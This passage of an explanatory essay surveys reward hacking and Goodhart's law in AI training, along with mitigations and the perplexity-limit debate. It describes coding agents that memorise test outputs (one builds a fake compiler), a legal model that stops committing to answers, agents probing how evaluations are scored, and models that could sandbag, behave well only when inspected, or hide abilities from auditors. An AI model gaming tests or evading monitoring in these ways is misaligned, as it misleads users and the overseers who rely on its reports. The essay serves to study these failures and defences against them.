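The checklist itself was also a problem, and a better judge didn't solve it. About 90% of the checklist's weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could go wrong.

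Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows how the panel's ratings without the checklists changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
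|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. The checklist mostly rewarded mentioning a fact, which is much easier than making sure it is true and relevant.

This is among the strongest recent measurements because it distinguishes the judge's mistakes in applying the checklist from omissions in the checklist itself. However, the panel consists of AI models. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about individual items roughly as often as experts agree with each other, but the researchers didn't have experts compare whole answers. The panel may also dislike long answers more than patients would. The researchers ran each kind of training only once.

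### Legal answers that ran out of room

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model to sound like a lawyer and checked whether its answers were right. They counted the citations, legal jargon and words in each answer, and compared each count with the untrained model's average. The reward was a weighted sum of the differences, with weights of 1.0 for citations, 0.7 for jargon and 0.3 for length, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

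The questions were yes-or-no legal problems of 16 kinds, so the researchers could check the answers against a key. They told the model to end with either "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The main test had 320 questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Gave a yes or no as instructed | 90.0% | 10.9% |
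| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, meaning that the model learned not to commit itself. They acknowledge that the model may instead have run out of room before giving an answer. The experiment cut off every response at 256 tokens, and by the end of training the responses were exactly that long. The reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. The instructions put the answer on the last line, so a model that writes until the cutoff never reaches it.

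Running the trained model again with a higher limit would help to show whether it had learned not to answer or was cut off before it could. A clear yes or no would mean the cut-off was the problem. The length reward caused the failure in either case, but only a learned habit of not answering would support the more worrying description.

The last row of the table is based on about 35 answers, too few to show whether the model kept its legal reasoning ability. On a separate set of 84 questions used to monitor training, the trained model answered only five and got one right. The researchers trained one model once, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat.

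A count of plausible citations would have been as easy to inflate as the original count. On the 84 questions, the trained model produced 12 case names, and all of them passed an automatic check for plausibility, which required little more than a name of at least three letters on each side of the "v." One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times.

The experiment shows how much a small mistake in a reward can matter. The researchers estimate that a bare correct answer would have scored about −1.1, while the typical answer late in training scored about 1.0. A small bonus for correctness would therefore not have made a short, correct answer score higher. The experiment doesn't predict what commercial legal assistants will do, because no sensible developer would use a reward that ignores correctness.

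### Programs that pass the tests

In programming, developers can replace the judge with automatic tests, which run the program and compare its output with the right answer. A confident tone doesn't improve the test results, but tests cover only some of the ways people will use a program.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how weak tests affect training. Two copies of a small coding model practised on the same 250 short tasks. One copy earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison five times and published the main predictions in advance. After training, Zhang used the larger set of tests to score both copies on tasks they hadn't practised.

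The weak tests inflated the reward by about 8.4 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others seem to have failed because of quirks in the stronger tests. But on new tasks, the copy trained with the stronger tests was only 0.2 points ahead of the copy trained with the weak ones, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than 0.75 points.

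The score was wrong, but training on it hardly made the model worse. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they didn't become more common during training. The weak tests seem to have rewarded these existing errors without teaching the model to look for more. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Zhang doesn't claim that this would hold for larger models, longer training or harder tasks.

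Score inflation seems to be worse on longer tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave current coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The researchers didn't train the agents on the tests, but the agents could run a visible set any number of times while revising their work. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination, as real users would need them.

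Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the hidden scores were often much lower. For one agent, Claude Code, the gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three ways of organising its search. The worst gap was 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines, but 100 on programs of over 25,000 lines, where the code passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. More time didn't reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the agents kept revising.

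One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It produced 2,900 lines that recognised the test inputs and looked up the expected outputs. Each memorised answer passed a test but was useless for any other input.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that tries to make its features work together and fails can show the same gap as one that memorises the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from a lack of skill. The cause may not matter much to the customer, who either way gets a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. It matters to developers, because a more skilled agent would fix an honest failure but might get better at cheating.

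### How often does this happen?

In the experiments on judges and checklists, researchers looked for failures, so the results can't be used to estimate how common failures are. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how common they are in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. They randomly generated a true reward and an unrelated one, then blended the two to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. Because they knew the true reward exactly, they didn't need a stand-in for human judgement.

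The researchers then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of about 30,000 results, the true reward rose and then fell. This happened when the proxy was different enough from the true reward that enough optimisation made the agent switch to a different plan. With a closer proxy, the best plan stayed the same and full optimisation was safe.

The 19.3% figure doesn't carry over to real systems. Developers try to choose a good proxy, while Karwowski and colleagues generated theirs at random, so the rate in real systems could be lower. But it could also be higher, because their agents could choose only from a short list of moves and couldn't invent new ways to inflate their scores.

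Audits of real training data give some idea of how often models could inflate their scores. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempted software repairs from data that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4%, the repair passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct one in a case that the task described. Zhang's results suggest that such errors may not always damage the model that learns from them.

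There are also signs that the gap between test results and quality is growing. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of software repairs that passed a popular benchmark's tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected a growing share of these repairs for being poor quality, breaking something else or missing the point of the request. In August 2026, METR concluded that a group of AI agents that had misbehaved during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly interested in learning how the evaluation was scored.

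Nobody has a good estimate of inflation in deployed systems, partly because the true value of an individual answer is usually unknown. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting known loopholes in test environments, so that a program can record whenever an agent uses one. This count is reliable, but it covers only the planted loopholes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks based on software rules that a computer can apply exactly, so every answer has a true score to compare with its reward. Most things people ask an AI to do, such as explaining a diagnosis or writing a story, don't have rules like that.

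## Choosing objectives that are harder to inflate

Designers who must rely on a proxy can still choose which one to use and how hard to optimise it. As in the thought experiments, we can test each design by looking for the easiest way an agent could raise its score.

### Can a proxy be impossible to game?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy as hackable if an agent could switch from one policy to another that raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. A proxy is unhackable if no such switch exists. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable but useless, so they set it aside as trivial.

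Suppose an agent has three policies.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the policies in the same order, so no switch from one policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other. But the agent might also choose a policy at random. If it follows A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, its expected true reward is 0.8 and its expected proxy reward is 4. Switching from B to this mixture raises the proxy by 3 and lowers the true reward by 0.2, so the proxy is hackable.

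The proxy would rule out every such mixture only if it put B exactly halfway between C and A, as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and a designer who could write such a proxy would have little need for one. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, but they can differ from the true reward only in which policies they rank as tied.

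The definition is stricter than designers need. In the example, A is the best policy under both rewards, so an agent that maximises the hackable proxy does what its designer wants. Under the definition, any disagreement between the rewards, however small, makes the proxy hackable, even if it concerns only policies that no maximiser would choose. Almost every useful proxy is hackable in this sense, so designers should care more about how much true value an agent would give up for a higher score than about whether the proxy is hackable.

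### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often add bonuses to help an agent learn, and the simulated bicycle that rode in circles shows how this can go wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe form of bonus. The designers give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might represent how close the state is to the goal. An agent that moves from *s* to *s′* receives a bonus of

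γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait. Ng and colleagues prove that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designers choose.

Take three states in a loop, with potentials of 0, 5 and 8, and let γ be 1.

| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| First state to second | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Second state to third | 8 − 5 = +3 |
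| Third state back to first | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| Whole loop | 0 |

The agent earns nothing by going round, however many laps it does.

The bonuses cancel on any route because the agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves. After *T* steps, the discounted total is γ^*T* × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. In tasks that end, designers have to give every final state a potential of zero, or the bonus will reward the agent for where it stops.

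The bonus is also a rare case of an unhackable proxy. It changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the new reward ranks policies the same way as the old one. But it doesn't fix flaws in the original reward, so if that reward counts nails, making pins is still the best policy.

### Paying less for each further unit

A research assistant that earns one point per source can keep raising its score by adding more sources. Its developers could instead halve the credit for each additional source, giving 1 point for the first, 0.5 for the second and so on, so that no answer earns more than 2 points. Even a small deduction for length would then outweigh the credit for a fiftieth source.

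Diminishing credit also reduces the harm from misjudging how much different goods matter. Suppose an agent has 100 to spend on two goods that cost 1 per unit, and the true value is log *x* + log *y*. The best split is 50 and 50. If the designers mistakenly use 0.8 log *x* + 0.2 log *y*, the agent buys 80 and 20, which is as good as splitting a budget of 80 evenly. If they had used 0.8*x* + 0.2*y*, with no diminishing credit, the agent would have spent everything on *x*.

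This doesn't help with a good that the designers leave out, since the agent still spends nothing on it. It also doesn't distinguish real units from imitations. The agent in the earlier example could buy real units for 10 each or imitations for 0.01 each. If its score were the square root of the number of units, 10,000 imitations would score 100 and ten real units, for the same money, would score about 3.2, so the agent would still buy only imitations.

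### Making imitations expensive

Designers can make an imitation cost more by checking for it. Suppose the factory owner pays 10 cents per nail and a pin costs 0.1 cents to make. The owner inspects one unit in every 100 at random, refuses to pay for any pin and fines the manager *F* cents for it. The average profit on a pin is then

0.99 × 10 − 0.1 − 0.01*F* = 9.8 − 0.01*F* cents.

A fine above $9.80 makes pins unprofitable, even though the owner never looks at 99% of the output.

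However, the inspection is itself a proxy. If the inspector only weighs the nails, the manager can supply ten-gram lumps of scrap. Hammering each sampled nail into a plank is a better test, because making a usable nail is probably the easiest way to pass it. Similarly, a coding agent can memorise the answers to visible tests, as the one that wrote a fake compiler did, but not to tests written after it finishes.

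Random inspection also works only if the agent can't tell which units someone will inspect. An AI that recognised the inspections could do good work during them and cheat the rest of the time.

### Pricing each unit when it arrives

Remeasuring a price as quantity grows stops an agent from earning credit for a surplus, but it can also reward scarcity. Designers can avoid this by crediting each unit at its value when it arrives and not revaluing earlier units. Suppose six successive units are worth 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. If all units are repriced at the latest value, total credit peaks at 18 with three units, so the agent does best by stopping there, even though the next two units are still worth something. If each unit is credited at its value on arrival, the total rises to 30 by the fifth unit and the sixth adds nothing.

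| Units | All at the first price | All at the latest price | Each at its own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 28 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

An agent paid the first unit's price for every unit never stops producing. An agent paid the latest unit's price for every unit stops at three, and would destroy two if it had five. The last column equals the true total value, so an agent paid that amount produces five units and gains nothing from a sixth.

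The agent could still deliver five units, destroy them, and deliver five more for another 30 points. The designers can prevent this by subtracting a unit's value when it disappears. The reward then equals the change in total value, so a cycle of delivering and destroying units earns nothing, like the loop of three states.

Somebody also has to supply the values, and if the agent can influence that person, changing the valuation may be easier than making something useful. For example, the AI that paid people two cents to buy one-cent paperclips would pass a test that relied on fresh prices and willing buyers.

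### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

Designers may know roughly how well a proxy tracks the true goal without knowing where it goes wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proposes a training method that uses this knowledge. The method starts with a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations that policy encounters. Many possible true rewards fit this assumption, so the method trains the agent to do as well as it can under whichever of them is worst for the agent.

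We can think of the true reward as part proxy and part something unknown. In the worst case, the unknown part is bad wherever the agent has departed from the reference policy. Let *P* be the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's. Let *D* be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward improves by at least

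*r* × *P* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *P*²)

standard deviations. The last square root measures how much the agent has changed its behaviour beyond what it needed to raise the proxy by *P*.

Suppose *r* is 0.8. A modest policy with *P* = 1 and *D* = 2 is sure to improve the true reward by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An aggressive one with *P* = 2 and *D* = 13 has a higher proxy reward, but its lower bound is 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, so it might reduce the true reward, and the method selects the modest policy instead.

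Liu and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards fast vehicles, while the true reward concerns commuting time. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out political costs. They compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method that penalises *D* alone. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) and which of nine values of *r*, from 0.1 to 0.9, made the new method beat the reference policy.

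| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | New method | Values of *r* that beat the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | not given |

The new method beat the reference policy on every task, while ORPO did worse than the reference policy on the pandemic task. ORPO beat the new method on three tasks, but Liu and colleagues note that its settings were chosen using the true reward, which real designers can't see. The new method gives up part of the gain to reduce the risk of loss.

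The main difficulty, shown in the last column, is that designers have to assume a value for *r*. With *r* at 0.7, the tomato score fell from 8.24 to 0.16. A more pessimistic *r* of 0.1 didn't make the agent safer either, and gave a score of 0.13. Designers could estimate *r* by measuring the true reward in a sample of cases. But if 100 cases gave an estimate of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71, which includes both settings that worked well for the tomatoes and the 0.7 that failed badly.

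The worst-case scores are also less reassuring than the averages. Copying the reference policy would give a worst-case score of exactly 0, while the new method scored −268 in the traffic test and −63 in the pandemic test. ORPO scored far lower at matching settings, about −51,000 and −292,000, though the comparison covered only a narrow range of ORPO's penalties. So the new method greatly reduced the possible harm in these tests but didn't guarantee an improvement over the reference policy.

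The guarantee also excludes anything the reference policy never does. If a factory has only ever made ten-gram nails, a correlation measured there gives no information about pins. In theory the method handles this well, because it treats unfamiliar behaviour as possibly terrible and avoids it, though it would also avoid a better kind of nail. In practice, a neural network has to detect unfamiliar behaviour. It detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare cases.

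### Optimising less

Designers can also keep an imperfect proxy and limit how hard the agent pursues it. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed an agent that starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. This makes each action at most 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most 1/*q* times as high.

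Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans. The proxy scores 9,999 of them correctly, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other plan exploits a loophole. It has the highest proxy score, but its true value is −500.

| Plans kept | Chance of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 4.95 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 9.0 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 4.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | −41 |
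| Single best | 100% | −500 |

Keeping the top 10% gets most of the available benefit at little risk. But as with Goldilocks' law, you can't tell from the proxy scores that 10% is a good choice.

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If the factory manager tries nail weights at random between 0 and 10 grams, the 10% of designs with the highest counts all weigh under 1 gram, so a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% makes only useless pins. If the base distribution instead consists of designs that careful managers have used in the past, and only one in a million of those was a pin, the chance of choosing a pin is at most one in 100,000, because choosing from the top 10% makes any design at most ten times as likely.

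The protection also weakens when the agent makes many separate choices. With *q* at 10%, each choice can make a harmful step up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of six steps can become a million times as likely. Designers can avoid this by having the agent rank whole plans, but these are harder to list and evaluate.

An aspiration-based agent aims for a score that is good enough instead of the highest one. Suppose the agent has $100 to spend and must obtain eight units. It has no reason to buy more than eight. It can reach its target with eight real units for $80 or eight imitations for 8 cents.

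The target removes the reason to go to extremes, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to buy real units. If the designers also tell the agent to save money, it will buy the imitations. They could tell it to prefer familiar methods instead, which would probably lead it to buy real units.

The wording of the target also matters, because an agent that only has to get eight units on average could accept a 1 in 1,250 chance of 10,000 imitations and otherwise get nothing. Designers can prevent this by limiting how much the score may vary.

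### When to change the objective or stop

Requiring an AI to have rational preferences may not remove the need to write an objective. In decision theory, an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. One axiom is that if it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it also prefers *a* to *c*. Neth argues that the axioms don't restrict what the agent wants, so an AI that obeyed them could still kill everyone. Telling the AI to learn people's preferences wouldn't make it easier to specify an objective, because, under suitable assumptions, learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function.

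Another remedy is to change the proxy whenever it stops working. As described earlier, the version backed by a proof requires designers to measure features they may have left out because they couldn't measure them. Neth adds that they must also hold every feature outside the current proxy constant. Neth agrees that changing proxies or using several at once sometimes helps, but an agent can still sacrifice anything that none of them covers.

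Neth is more sympathetic to "chill optimization", in which people let the agent maximise a proxy until things get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. This seems plausible for public policy, but harm may take time to appear. If a recommendation system damages its users' well-being and the effects take a year to show, another year of damage will already be on the way when its designers stop it. Unrelated events can also mislead the designers. For example, a strong economy could improve users' well-being enough to hide the harm the system does.

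With AI, the remedy also depends on being able to switch the system off. Neth thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation. That seems right, since designers can test an off switch without first agreeing on everything people value.

### Is there one true goal?

Every design so far assumes there is a true goal for the proxy to approximate. Some alignment researchers reject this assumption when the goal is to satisfy human values in general. Human brains don't contain a written list of values, so anyone inferring a person's values has to decide what counts as evidence.

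A smoker may buy cigarettes every day and say that she wants to quit. An AI that infers her values from her purchases will conclude that she wants cigarettes, while one that relies on her words will conclude that she doesn't. According to these researchers, there may be no further fact about her "real" values that makes one answer correct.

If a person has no single true goal, we can't define Goodhart's law as a gap between a proxy and that goal. But a similar problem may arise when several reasonable models of the person give similar ratings to ordinary options and different ratings to extreme ones. Strongly optimising any one model may then select an option that the others rate as terrible.

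| Option | Model based on purchases | Model based on words | Model based on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Help with quitting | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Unlimited free cigarettes | 10 | −5 | −9 |

An AI that maximised the first model would give her unlimited cigarettes. An AI that avoided any option with a very low rating would help her quit without having to decide which model is true. The researchers recommend this kind of caution and warn against trusting any model of human values beyond the range in which people have tested it.

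This objection matters less for narrow tasks. Builders know whether a nail holds two planks together, and no theory of human values is likely to make pins useful to them. It matters more for designs in which an AI grows ever more certain of one final account of what people want. Training against the worst plausible goal is fairly robust to it, because the method already considers many candidate goals. But someone still has to decide which candidates are reasonable, because if the list includes every conceivable goal, anything the AI does will score badly on at least one of them.

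### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

These tests apply to perplexity, a metric that developers might soon adopt. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, recommends that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. To slow AI development, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

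Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it didn't see in training. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number means better predictions. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99.

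Perplexity is a good measure of progress partly because it is hard to improve by cheating. As long as the test text stays secret, a model can lower its perplexity only by predicting better. But if perplexity must stay above a limit, a developer close to that limit has an incentive to raise it without weakening the model, which is easy to do by making the model's predictions on the test worse.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter "Z". The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Giving "Z" a tiny probability instead would also raise perplexity. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a "Z" and the model gives each of these a probability of *e*^(−200). Its average loss rises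 by about 0.2, which would raise a perplexity of 2 to about 2.44, even if it predicts everything else as well as before.

Auditors would easily spot that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. A developer could change its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model splits a passage into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8, so the passage has a probability of 1/512 and the perplexity is 8. If another model splits it into nine tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the passage still has a probability of 1/512, but the perplexity is 2. Measuring the loss per character would solve this problem. Auditors would find it harder to judge a developer that started training its models to predict several tokens at once, since the developer might have good reasons to do so.

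Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes. One is that developers could change their training methods to make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model.

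His other objections concern reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining and which the loss doesn't measure. The table shows Anthropic's capability scores for four OpenAI models, as reported by 凤凰网.

| Model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | about the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | about the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | higher than GPT-4.5 |

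A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses, so the limit would not have detected 22 points of improvement. Kaplan worries that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

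The cheapest way for a developer to get around the limit without cheating may be to leave its pretrained model alone and spend more on reinforcement learning. Capability gained after pretraining is a feature the limit leaves out, like the omitted features in the proofs, except that developers would increase it instead of sacrificing it.

Ivanov estimates how much this matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which studies reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The figure also comes from a period with no limit, and developers would presumably put more effort into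 reinforcement learning if they had one.

Halving the speed could still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal despite its flaws, because they expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and developers to improve the standard over time. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that capabilities could jump if someone broke or relaxed the limit. They would therefore prefer to restrict research on such methods too.

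The proposal also needs a common test. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so nobody can compare their losses directly. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared dataset. It could also hire auditors to read the training code and briefly retrain a model to check whether its developer had hidden some of its ability.

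Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would cover the gains from reinforcement learning. But a developer could lower these scores with little effort too, because a capable model can get questions wrong on purpose. Auditors would again have to retrain models to recover hidden abilities, and a model that was good at evading monitoring might be good at hiding that ability from them.
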